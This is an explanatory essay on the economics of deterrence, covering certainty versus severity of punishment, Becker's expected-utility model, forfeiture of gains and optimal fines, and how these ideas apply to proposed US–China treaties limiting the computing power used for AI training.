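# Certainty versus severity of punishment, from the economics of crime to AI compute treaties

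## Punishment, detection and treaties that limit AI computing power

Deterrence means discouraging an act before anyone commits it, usually by threatening a penalty. An enforcer can strengthen the threat by catching more violators or by punishing each one more heavily. For example, a government might forbid factories to discharge waste into a river and fine them $50,000 for each illegal discharge its inspectors catch. If they catch one in ten, the expected penalty (the probability of the penalty multiplied by its size) is $5,000 per discharge. On a fixed budget, the government can raise this to $10,000 by moving staff from other work until inspectors catch two in ten, or by doubling the fine. Doubling the fine only requires a change in the law, while extra inspectors need salaries every year. The inspectors are still worth paying for if they prevent enough additional dumping, so the government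 needs to know how factory owners respond to each change.

Criminologists and economists have studied that response for decades, mostly in ordinary crime. People who want an international limit on the computing power used to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice. In their case, the potential violator is a state, and the reward for cheating could be far larger than the savings from an illegal drainpipe.

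### Certainty, severity and celerity

Three properties of a punishment recur in this literature. Certainty is the probability that someone detects a violation and a penalty follows. Severity is the size of the penalty. Celerity is how soon the penalty comes after the violation.

The certainty of punishment depends on three steps, and a violator goes unpunished if any of them fails. An inspector has to detect the violation, someone has to attribute it to the responsible party with enough proof to act on, and an authority has to respond. Suppose the river inspectors detect a tenth of discharges and can prove which factory was responsible for eight in ten of those, and the ministry fines half of the factories it has proof against. Certainty is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4 per cent, so the original $50,000 fine amounts to an expected penalty of $2,000, rather than the $5,000 that the detection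 rate alone would imply. Hiring more inspectors raises only the detection rate.

Most of the evidence concerns the first step, getting caught. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency, summarised the field in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), drawing on a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. NIJ defines certainty as the likelihood of being caught and punished, but its main finding is only about the chance of being caught, which deters far more than even draconian punishment. NIJ adds that there is no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. The later steps may still matter, because people would presumably soon stop fearing a police force whose arrests never had consequences.

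Only the risk that a potential violator perceives can influence their decision, and it may differ from the actual risk. According to NIJ, police deter crime by strengthening offenders' belief that they are likely to be caught, and heavier sentences do little to deter it partly because offenders know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. Doubling a fine does not deter factory owners who have not heard about the change, and a surveillance method likewise does not deter a state that does not know about it. This is a problem for states because their intelligence agencies normally keep their methods secret, which may help them catch violators without discouraging violations.

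Deterrence by punishment, the kind discussed so far, threatens a penalty after the act, such as a prison sentence for burglary. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a good lock does. Many measures do some of both. A police officer outside a shop can interrupt a robbery as well as arrest the robber. Treaty inspections could also do both if they found a violation early enough for other states to stop it.

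### From Beccaria to Becker

The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a moderate punishment people cannot escape impresses them more than a terrible one they hope to avoid. He also wanted punishment to be prompt, so that people would connect it with the crime. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham built on this argument in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), adding that legislators must make a punishment heavier to compensate when it is uncertain or distant. The idea that certainty deters better and the idea that severity can replace it when certainty is hard to achieve can lead to different policies in practice.

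Neither idea had a formal model until the American economist Gary Becker supplied one in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, Becker (1974) noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought changing the probability of punishment had more effect than changing its size. He could find no prominent theory of crime that helped explain why. The essay treats offending as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes to that person, each weighted by its probability) exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. In this view, offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, not in their basic motivation. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as much as robbery, and the equations, set out in the next section, are not specific to any of these offences.

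Becker also gave figures for the cost of catching offenders. In 1965 American governments spent more than $3 billion on police and courts, and spending on seven major felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence and $2,000 per arrest. Since enforcement uses up resources, Becker asked how much of it a society should buy, or, in the essay's words, "how many offenses should be permitted".

### What a compute treaty would limit

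In AI, "compute" means computing power. A compute treaty here means a proposed international agreement that limits or monitors the chips used to develop advanced AI. It could limit the chips themselves, what their owners do with them, or both. The activity of most concern is training, in which a computer adjusts an AI model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations).

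The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, gives the usual reasons for monitoring chips, even though data, algorithms and skilled people also matter. Developers of the most capable models need compute, and the amount they use in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large installations are easy to spot. Governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a monitoring system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms. Most of these are reasons to expect that violations would be detectable, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone would respond to one.

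A monitoring system must check that the chips a state has declared do only what the treaty allows, and that the state has no large stock of undeclared ones. On the first task, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. Experts disagree more about mechanisms built into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for these that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. A later section covers how likely outsiders would be to find a hidden programme.

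### Two proposals

The more fully drafted proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published that November, contains a complete treaty text with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would not need approval.

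These limits depend on knowing where the chips are. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip. Parties would have to keep any cluster of connected chips above 16 units, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspection. They would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

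The limit of 16 chips is based on their speed. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²² FLOP takes them roughly a week, and a run of 10²⁴ would take about two years. An unregistered cluster just under the limit is therefore too slow to be much use for prohibited training. This protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. After two years at that pace, the same cluster could match the result of today's two-year run in under three months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, although its drafters concede that doing so is controversial and normally a bad idea.

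They would also have preferred to limit an AI's abilities rather than the computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

Plan A, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, involves the same two countries and the same chips but aims at a different outcome. The group's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, outlines the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Alexander reports the group's estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Development then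 continues under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together, pausing in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most capable humans.

Because the aims differ, inspectors have to look for different things. Any large new training run violates MIRI's text, whereas Plan A allows large runs that are done openly. A party cheats under Plan A by exceeding the ceiling or keeping chips outside the system.

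Alexander calls the arrangement "trustless", meaning that each side could gain from it even if it expected the other to cheat wherever possible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, rejects the word because the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. Friedman also argues that monitoring might reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

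No compute treaty is in force in December 2026, and the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, are not close to one. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that at their September meeting in Washington the presidents promised further talks and discussion of a way to notify each other of AI incidents. Earlier that month President Trump had rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be unattainable. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no joint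 limit on compute. It does describe American restrictions on which chips China may buy, but these are export controls imposed without China's consent, not a treaty.

### Offenders and states

Parties to a compute treaty seem to face much the same problem as those who enforce criminal law. Like the river ministry, they can spend more on finding violations or threaten worse consequences for them. Criminologists have decades of data on that choice, while no such data exist for compute treaties. It is unclear whether the findings about crime apply to treaties.

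Studies of crime draw on very large numbers of offenders and offences, so researchers can see how crime rates change when policing or sentencing changes. A compute treaty would have perhaps two parties capable of a serious violation, and each would be a government with its own intelligence services and lawyers rather than an individual.

There is also no police force above the parties to a treaty. Each would be inspector, suspect and judge, and Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Unlike ordinary criminal suspects, the parties also negotiate how closely they are watched. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban came down to the annual quota of on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven, Moscow would accept three, and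 the comprehensive ban fell through.

A police force can tolerate some theft, and Becker's framework is a way to work out how much, but the MIRI drafters hold that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once. A successful violation could also put the violator beyond punishment. Alexander discusses the possibility that a hidden programme might eventually give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. How much a government expects to gain from cheating depends on what it believes about the technology. If its leaders thought, as MIRI does, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill its makers too, they would have little reason to cheat. Leaders who thought they could keep control of it might expect to gain more than any penalty could take away.

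## How a rational offender weighs the chance of being caught against the penalty

Becker quoted a 1965 remark by Lord Shawcross, a former British attorney general, as an example of the judges' belief that the probability of punishment matters more than its size: "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." Becker concluded that if this is true, offenders must like taking risks.

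That conclusion follows from his equations only if convicted offenders keep what they gained. If they also lose the gain, the chance of getting caught can matter more than the penalty even to people who dislike risk.

### The expected utility of an offence

Suppose someone is considering a single offence with two possible outcomes. Either they escape punishment and have an income of Y, or a court convicts them and they have Y minus a penalty f. Becker defines the expected utility of the offence as

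EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, and 1 − p is the probability of escaping it. Y is the offender's income from the offence, including the money value of psychic rewards such as excitement. The penalty f is also measured in money. It is either the amount of the fine or, for a prison sentence, the earnings the prisoner loses plus the value they place on their lost freedom. The function U gives the utility of an amount of money, meaning how much the person values having it. The person offends if the expected utility of the offence, EU, exceeds the utility of their best alternative.

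Y appears in both terms, so a convicted burglar in this model is punished but still benefits from the stolen money.

The shape of U describes the person's attitude to risk. Given a choice between $100 for certain and a coin toss for $200 or nothing, a risk-averse person takes the $100, a risk-preferring person takes the coin toss, and a risk-neutral person does not mind which. The slope of U, written U′, is the value of one more dollar. For a risk-averse person this slope falls as income rises, because the second $100 is worth less to them than the first. For a risk-preferring person it rises, and for a risk-neutral person it is constant.

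### Comparing equal percentage changes

The judges' belief is about changes in p, a probability, and f, a sum of money. Because these have different units, Becker compares equal percentage changes. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another, so the question is whether expected utility has a larger elasticity with respect to p or to f.

A rise in the chance of being caught, p, shifts probability from escaping, with utility U(Y), to paying the penalty, with utility U(Y − f). Expected utility therefore falls by U(Y) − U(Y − f) per unit of p. A rise in the penalty, f, affects the offender only if he is caught, which happens with probability p, so expected utility falls by pU′(Y − f) per unit of f.

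A one per cent rise in p is a rise of 0.01p, and a one per cent rise in f is a rise of 0.01f. Multiplying through gives the two effects:

- One per cent more p lowers EU by 0.01 × p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)].
- One per cent more f lowers EU by 0.01 × p × f × U′(Y − f).

Dividing both by 0.01 × p × f leaves a simple comparison. The effect of p is larger if

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average slope of U between Y − f and Y, and the right side is the slope at Y − f. If the slope rises with income, the average exceeds the slope at Y − f, and p has the larger effect. If the slope falls with income, f has the larger effect, and if it is constant, the two effects are equal. So a one per cent rise in p deters more than a one per cent rise in f only if the offender prefers risk, at least over the range of incomes between Y − f and Y.

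Some numbers may help. Let Y be 100 and f be 50, and consider three people with different utility functions.

| Offender | Utility of an amount x | Effect of p: U(100) − U(50) | Effect of f: 50 × U′(50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 2.93 | 3.54 |
| Risk-neutral | x | 50 | 50 |
| Risk-preferring | x² | 7,500 | 5,000 |

The units of utility are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The risk-averse person responds about 20 per cent more to the penalty than to the probability, while the risk-preferring person responds 50 per cent more to the probability.

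A rare, heavy penalty is a bigger gamble than a frequent, light one. A 10 per cent chance of losing 50 and a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 both carry an average loss of 5. Someone who dislikes risk fears the 10 per cent chance of losing 50 more, while someone who likes risk prefers it to the smaller, more likely loss.

Becker cited early studies of seven felonies in which the probability of punishment usually had the larger effect, and took this as a sign that offenders like risk. He inferred that such offenders would earn less from crime, at the margin, than they could from safer legal work, because people who enjoy a gamble will accept worse average returns from it. On this account, whether crime pays depends directly on offenders' taste for risk and not on how efficient the police are.

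A similar result holds for people who decide how much to offend, such as a taxpayer choosing how much income to hide. Heineke (1977), in *Economic Models of Criminal Behavior*, showed that under fairly mild conditions a risk-averse person cuts back more when the penalty rises by a given percentage than when the chance of being caught rises by the same percentage. He could not determine whether a heavier penalty reduces offending by a risk-preferring person, because it lowers the average return but also widens the gap between the outcomes of escaping and being caught, which such a person likes.

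The idea that offenders like risk is hard to reconcile with Becker's claim that their basic motivation is no different from anyone else's, because most people seem to be risk-averse, at least about money. In *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, Mungan and Klick (2016) describe how legal scholars nevertheless accepted the inference that offenders like risk and used it in arguments about sentencing and plea bargaining. Mungan and Klick think the inference is unsafe, for several reasons unrelated to attitudes to risk.

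### When getting caught also costs the gain

The economists William Brown and Morgan Reynolds gave one of these reasons in 1973. They measured the offender's loss from their income before the crime, rather than from their income after a successful one. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, sets the two versions side by side. In the Brown and Reynolds version, expected utility is

EU = pU(W − f) + (1 − p)U(W + g)

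W is the person's present income and g is the gain from the offence. An offender who escapes punishment has W + g, while one who is punished loses the gain and pays the penalty f, leaving W − f. The person offends if EU, the expected utility of offending, is greater than U(W), the utility of staying honest.

For a risk-neutral offender, utility is just money, and the expected profit from offending is

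(1 − p)g − pf = g − p(g + f)

A rise in p now costs the offender g + f for each unit, because every additional conviction takes away the gain and adds the penalty. A rise in f still costs only p for each unit. A one per cent rise in p therefore lowers expected profit by 0.01 × p(g + f), and a one per cent rise in f lowers it by 0.01 × pf. The ratio of the two is

(g + f)/f

This ratio is greater than one whenever a convicted offender loses any gain from the crime. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 50, the ratio is 3, so a one per cent rise in the chance of conviction deters a risk-neutral offender three times as much as a one per cent rise in the penalty.

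A person who dislikes risk can also respond more to the probability of being caught than to the penalty. Suppose the risk-averse person from the table, whose utility is the square root of their money, has a present income of 100, a possible gain of 100 and a penalty of 50. The effect of p is √200 − √50, or 7.07, and the effect of f is still 3.54. This person responds twice as strongly to the probability as to the penalty, although in Becker's version they responded more to the penalty. A greater response to p therefore no longer implies that offenders like risk.

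Risk aversion does not guarantee this result either. If the possible gain were only 10, the effect of p would be 3.42, and the penalty would again matter slightly more than p.

*Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences* (Klick and Mungan, 2014) extended the argument to offenders who lose only part of the gain. If they lose a share a of it when convicted, the ratio for a risk-neutral offender becomes (ag + f)/f. Any positive share makes p the stronger influence. Even without confiscation, prisoners may lose some of the benefit, because they usually can't spend the money until their release.

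The analysis changes if offenders lose the gain because the crime fails, rather than because someone confiscates the proceeds later. Brown and Reynolds gave the example of an "R. Hood" whom police catch while he is trying to rob an armoured car containing $1,000,000. Suppose that a quarter of such robberies fail, and that the police hire more detectives to trace robbers afterwards. The detectives don't change the failure rate, so they raise only the expected penalty. If successful robbers also keep the money after conviction, a risk-neutral robber again responds equally to p and f.

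Klick and Mungan show that raising p regains its advantage over raising the penalty if the same spending also makes crimes more likely to fail, which they think it usually does. Extra patrols interrupt some crimes, and offenders who expect more police spend longer preparing, which gives others more time to notice them. In these cases, some of the apparent effect of certain punishment comes from the lower chance that the crime will succeed, which is called deterrence by denial.

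Their explanation has testable implications. The probability of punishment should have a larger advantage over severity for theft than for violent crime, because someone who commits an assault usually immediately gets what they wanted. The advantage should also be larger for thefts of goods that the thief has to sell than for thefts of cash. Klick and Mungan acknowledged that the evidence available in 2014 could not distinguish their explanation from the idea that criminals like risk.

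This result also depends on defining severity as only the penalty that the authorities impose. If severity meant everything an offender loses on conviction, the total in the example would be 150 rather than 50. A one per cent rise in that total would then raise a risk-neutral offender's expected loss by exactly as much as a one per cent rise in p, and Becker's inference would hold. Klick and Mungan argue that scholars do not normally use the word this broadly.

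### The break-even probability and the exchange rate

The risk-neutral version also shows how likely punishment must be to deter someone. Expected profit is g − p(g + f), which is zero when

p = g/(g + f)

This is the break-even probability. The offence is worth committing, on average, only when the chance of being caught is lower. With g = 100 and f = 50, the break-even probability is 100/150, or 67 per cent.

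Suppose the actual chance of conviction is 30 per cent. The expected profit is then 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 55, so a risk-neutral person offends. An enforcer could deter them by raising the chance of conviction to just over 67 per cent and leaving the penalty unchanged, or by keeping the chance at 30 per cent and raising the penalty from 50 to just over 233.

The break-even probability depends on the penalty relative to the gain. If the gain rises to 1,000 while the penalty stays at 50, the break-even probability rises to 95 per cent. The penalty would have to rise to 500 to bring it back to 67 per cent. An enforcer who cannot increase the penalty in proportion to the gain therefore needs to catch almost everyone.

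Most enforcers make smaller adjustments, and for these it is useful to know how much of one change is worth how much of the other. A small rise in the probability, written dp, lowers expected profit by (g + f)dp. A rise in the penalty of df lowers it by p × df. Setting these equal gives the exchange rate:

df = (g + f)dp/p

With g = 100, f = 50 and p = 0.3, raising p by one percentage point reduces the expected profit by 1.5, the same as raising f by 150 × 0.01/0.3 = 5. This agrees with the earlier ratio of 3, since raising p from 30 to 31 per cent increases it by 3.3 per cent, while raising f from 50 to 55 increases it by 10 per cent.

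The increase in penalty that deters as much as a one-percentage-point rise in p depends heavily on the starting value of p. If p is 5 per cent, the equivalent increase is 30 units, because offenders are rarely punished and so discount most of any increase. If p is 60 per cent, it is only 2.5 units. A heavier penalty also increases what an offender loses from each additional conviction. With a penalty of 500 instead of 50, raising p by one percentage point lowers the expected profit by 6 rather than 1.5. Detection and penalties are therefore partly complements, even though an enforcer can substitute one for the other.

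How much offenders lose on conviction matters as well. The table keeps g at 100 and f at 50.

| Share of the gain lost on conviction | Effect of one per cent more p, relative to one per cent more f | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None: even certain punishment does not deter |
| Half | 2 | 100 per cent |
| All | 3 | 67 per cent |

The violator in the top row gains 100 and, if caught, pays a penalty of 50 but keeps the gain. They come out 50 ahead even if the authorities punish every offence, so no amount of detection will deter them unless the penalty rises or the authorities take back the gain.

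All these figures assume risk-neutral offenders. If offenders have a present income of 100 and lose the whole gain when caught, the risk-averse person in the earlier example stops offending when the chance of being caught reaches 59 per cent, instead of 67 per cent. The risk-preferring person, whose utility is the square of their money, continues until it reaches 80 per cent.

### Penalties without a money value

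So far f has been a sum of money. This is straightforward for fines, but most serious crimes lead to prison, so Becker had to assume that every prison sentence is equivalent to some amount of money. Block and Lind (1975), in *Crime and Punishment Reconsidered*, challenged this assumption.

Heineke shows why some punishments have no money value. A person with income W who faces a punishment may find it exactly as bad as having a lower income, W*, and no punishment. The difference, f = W − W*, is the money value of the punishment. If someone who earns $40,000 would give up to $5,000 to avoid a month in jail, the value is $5,000. But someone facing life in prison might prefer to lose everything they will ever earn. Even an income of zero would then be better than the sentence, so neither W* nor f exists. Heineke notes that this happens when the punishment is severe enough or the person's lifetime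 income is low enough. Both conditions seem likely to be common among people who risk long sentences.

Guilt is also hard to convert into money. *The Supply of Legal and Illegal Activity* (Block and Heineke, 1973) describes an "absolutely honest" person who would never steal, however poor they were or however much they could take, because no sum could make up for the guilt. Even for people with more flexible ethics, the money value of guilt may change with their wealth and the time they already spend on crime. Block and Heineke therefore doubt that economists can convert every cost into money at the start and then ignore where the numbers came from. Once their model treats work, theft and wealth separately, reasonable assumptions about preferences no longer determine how people respond to changes in enforcement. Eide reports that in a later version that includes sentence length, a heavier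 penalty does not unambiguously deter crime.

This objection weakens the exchange rate more than the break-even probability. Someone making a single yes-or-no decision needs only a utility for each of three outcomes: success, punishment and staying honest. The break-even probability is then the utility of success minus that of honesty, divided by the utility of success minus that of punishment. None of the three outcomes has to be a sum of money. But an exchange rate such as 5 units of f for one percentage point of p makes no sense if the penalty has no units.

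There is another possible explanation for the judges' belief when the penalty is prison. In a second article from 1975, which Mungan and Klick summarise, Block and Lind showed that a person could be risk-averse about money and risk-preferring about prison sentences. This could be because people care less about events further in the future. If someone gives each year in prison 10 per cent less weight than the year before, a ten-year sentence is only about 6.5 times as bad as a one-year sentence. They would then respond more to a rise in the chance of prison than to a proportional rise in the length of the sentence, without enjoying risk in any ordinary sense.

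Stigma could have a similar effect. Mungan and Klick describe work by William Neilson and Harold Winter on costs that come with any conviction, such as losing friends. A higher chance of being caught makes these costs more likely, whereas a longer sentence may leave them unchanged.

### Reading risk preference into crime data

These explanations all accept that the probability of punishment has a larger effect than the penalty. Mendes (2004), in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, questions whether the data show this at all. She argues that certainty and severity combine into an expected cost, and sees no reason for governments to treat one as more important. She quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether they face a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. The average sentence is 3.65 days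 in both cases. (A criminal who discounts the future as above would care, and would be more worried by the one-in-100 chance.)

Mendes makes a conceptual objection and a statistical one. The conceptual objection is that attitudes to risk belong to individuals, so researchers cannot observe them in state-level statistics. Becker's result describes what a risk-preferring individual would do, but a pattern in state crime rates could have many other causes.

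Her statistical objection is that researchers usually define the crime rate as offences divided by population and the arrest rate as arrests divided by offences, so the number of offences appears in both. Suppose a state records 1,000 burglaries and 200 arrests, an arrest rate of 20 per cent. The next year victims report more of the burglaries they suffer, and the police record 1,250 burglaries and again make 200 arrests. The recorded crime rate rises by a quarter and the arrest rate falls to 16 per cent, even though burglars and police have done nothing differently. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that a lower arrest rate leads to more crime.

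Mendes tested the point on American data from 1970, covering 31 states for robbery and 32 for burglary. In a conventional analysis of robbery, a one per cent rise in the arrest rate went with a 1.87 per cent fall in crime, while a one per cent rise in time served went with a 0.68 per cent fall. When she split the ratios into their separate counts, the figure for arrests roughly halved for robbery. For burglary it fell from 0.52 to 0.05, well below the 0.31 for time served. When she re-estimated the model using the counts, only time served still had a statistically significant deterrent effect for either crime.

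The warning about ratios is sound, but the new estimates are not strong evidence for severity. The revised model uses the number of offences to help explain the number of offences per person, which leaves little for arrests to explain. Splitting the ratios also changes the meaning of the arrest figure. With the number of convictions held constant, it in effect measures arrests that lead to no conviction. A comparison of about 30 states in one year also cannot separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment.

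Mendes concludes that certainty and severity may have about equally strong effects, and she does not recommend moving resources from police to prisons. By Becker's reasoning, equal effects would mean that offenders are risk-neutral, but this again assumes that they keep their gains after conviction. If they lose them, a risk-neutral offender should respond more to p than to the penalty, and equal responses would be a sign of risk aversion. Researchers therefore cannot infer offenders' attitudes to risk from data of this kind without knowing what happens to the proceeds.

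### What offenders know and what enforcement costs

Offenders decide using their own estimates of p and f. Eide defines p as a subjective probability, and Becker says his approach does not require perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. This makes the model more plausible but harder to apply. In the worked example, raising the chance of conviction from 30 to 31 per cent is worth 5 units of penalty only if potential offenders notice it. The equations don't describe how people form these estimates or how accurate they are.

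The exchange rate between the chance of being caught and the penalty reflects only the offender's point of view, so it also leaves out the enforcer's costs. A higher fine costs the state almost nothing, but a longer prison sentence is expensive because each prisoner must be housed and guarded for longer. Becker's advice to combine very rare detection with very heavy fines, which he derived for offenders who are not risk-preferring, depends on these costs as well as on how offenders respond.

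## How an enforcer should divide effort between detection and penalties

Becker's advice to catch very few violators and fine them enormously is extreme, and few economists accept it as a practical policy. Much of the later literature is about which of its assumptions is wrong.

### Becker's social loss

Becker assumed that a government wants to minimise the total loss from crime, including what it spends on fighting crime. His formula, with k in place of his b, is

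L = D(O) + C(p, O) + kpfO

O is the number of offences. D is the damage they do, meaning the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with the probability of conviction, p, and the number of offences. The last term is the cost of punishment, where pO is the number of offences punished, f is the cost of each penalty to the offender, and k converts that cost into a cost to society as a whole.

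For fines, k is about zero, because other people receive what the offender pays. For prison, k is greater than one, because taxpayers bear a cost on top of the prisoner's loss. In the mid-1960s, the United States spent about $1 billion a year on prisons, probation and parole. The daily cost per person ranged from $0.38 for an adult on probation to $11 for a juvenile in detention.

A government that cared only about preventing offences could raise p almost to 1 and set f above any offender's gain. Under the formula, it might not want to, because near-certain detection is very expensive and at some point preventing one more offence costs more than the harm it would avoid.

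Stigler (1974) objected to subtracting the offender's gain from the damage. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, he asked what evidence there was that society places any positive value on the pleasure someone gets from murder or arson. The objection matters less for offences such as pollution, where the gain is a real saving in costs. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) write in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that leaving the gain out would make more deterrence worthwhile, and would tend to justify both heavier penalties and more detection.

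### The argument for rare, heavy fines

In the earlier example of the ministry that fines factories for discharging waste into a river, suppose factories make 200 illegal discharges a year when the expected fine is $5,000. Each discharge does $10,000 more harm than it saves the factory, so the net harm is $2 million a year. Each percentage point of detection probability costs the ministry $100,000 a year, and every factory it catches pays the fine.

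| Chance of being caught | Fine | Yearly cost of detection | Fines per year | Yearly social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $5 million | 100 | $7 million |
| 10% | $50,000 | $1 million | 20 | $3 million |
| 1% | $500,000 | $100,000 | 2 | $2.1 million |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $10,000 | One every five years | $2.01 million |

The expected fine is $5,000 in every row, so risk-neutral owners discharge equally often. The ministry also collects the same amount on average, $1 million a year. Only the cost of detection changes, falling as the fine rises. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders the loss is smallest when p is "arbitrarily close to zero" and the fine is correspondingly high. If owners dislike risk, a rare, high fine looks even better on this measure, because they fear it more and discharge less.

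The table follows Becker in assuming that factories keep their savings after conviction. If they forfeit the savings, the fine has to rise by slightly more than the table shows. A factory that saves $6,000 from a discharge would then lose $56,000 if caught under the 10 per cent policy, the $50,000 fine plus its savings. To keep its expected loss the same at 1 per cent, the ministry would need a fine of $554,000 rather than $500,000.

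Although prison is costly, it doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. The government can imprison 100 people for a year each or ten people for ten years each. Prison costs are the same, but the second policy needs fewer police. Polinsky and Shavell show that the longest possible sentence is therefore optimal if offenders regard ten years as ten times as bad as one. If offenders discount later years, as in Block and Lind's explanation, ten years at a tenth of the probability deters them less than one year at the full probability.

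Becker did not think this advice suited the major felonies, because he believed the people who commit them like risk. For such people, the best p and f lie between the extremes. But he thought the argument helped explain why some eighteenth- and nineteenth-century governments punished severely while catching few offenders. Police and courts visibly cost money and heavier punishments had no obvious cost, so governments were under constant political pressure to spend less on them and punish more heavily instead.

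In his model, Bentham's rule that less certain punishments should be more severe is right if a government can't change the probability of punishment. A government that can choose both probability and severity will often want more of each for more harmful offences. American practice in 1960 was at least consistent with this. About 58 per cent of known murders led to a conviction, and state prisoners served an average of ten years for murder. For burglary the figures were 13 per cent and two years.

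### What violators can pay

The first practical limit on fines is the violator's wealth. If a government cannot change the chance of catching violators, Polinsky and Shavell's formula for the best fine is h/p, where h is the harm from the violation and p is the chance of catching the violator. A discharge that does $20,000 of harm calls for a fine of $200,000 if inspectors catch one in ten, and $2 million if they catch one in a hundred. But a factory owner with only $500,000 will respond to a $2 million fine exactly as to a $500,000 fine. To bring this owner's expected fine up to $20,000, the government has to catch at least 4 per cent of discharges.

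A violator's wealth therefore sets the minimum level of detection needed for any desired amount of deterrence. *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) was among the first papers to point out that Becker's argument implies a fine equal to everything the violator owns. If the fine is any lower, the government can raise it, cut detection, and save money without changing anyone's behaviour. The government might also imprison violators who cannot pay enough, but only after fining them everything they own, since prison costs more than fines.

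Even then, the government should not spend enough to make the expected fine equal to the harm. Suppose the ministry reduces detection from 4 to 3.8 per cent, so that the expected fine falls from $20,000 to $19,000. The only additional discharges come from factories that save between $19,000 and $20,000, so each has a net cost to society of less than $1,000. The ministry saves $20,000 a year, so society gains if no more than 20 additional discharges follow. This argument depends on counting the factories' savings as a benefit, which Stigler would accept more readily for waste disposal than for arson.

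Violators also differ in wealth. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) finds that the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest people, and may be lower than most people's wealth. The poor can pay only small fines, so deterring them requires fairly frequent detection. At that rate of detection, the threat of losing everything they own would deter richer people even from acts whose benefits exceed the harm.

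### When violators dislike risk

Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1979 that a rare, heavy fine can be bad policy when people are risk-averse. Such people are easier to deter with this kind of fine, which seems to support Becker's advice, but those who still violate the rule bear a risk they dislike, and this reduces social welfare.

Suppose a factory owner has $100,000, and their utility is the square root of their wealth in thousands of dollars. A fine of $19,000 leaves them with $81,000, so their utility falls from 10 to 9. With a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the expected loss of utility is 0.2. A fine of the whole $100,000 reduces their utility from 10 to zero, so a 2 per cent chance of being caught produces the same expected loss.

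These two policies deter the owner equally, but the average fine is $3,800 under the first and $2,000 under the second. With 50 violators a year, the government collects $90,000 less in fines under the second policy and has to make up the difference through taxes. Reducing detection from 20 to 2 per cent is worthwhile only if it saves more than $90,000 a year.

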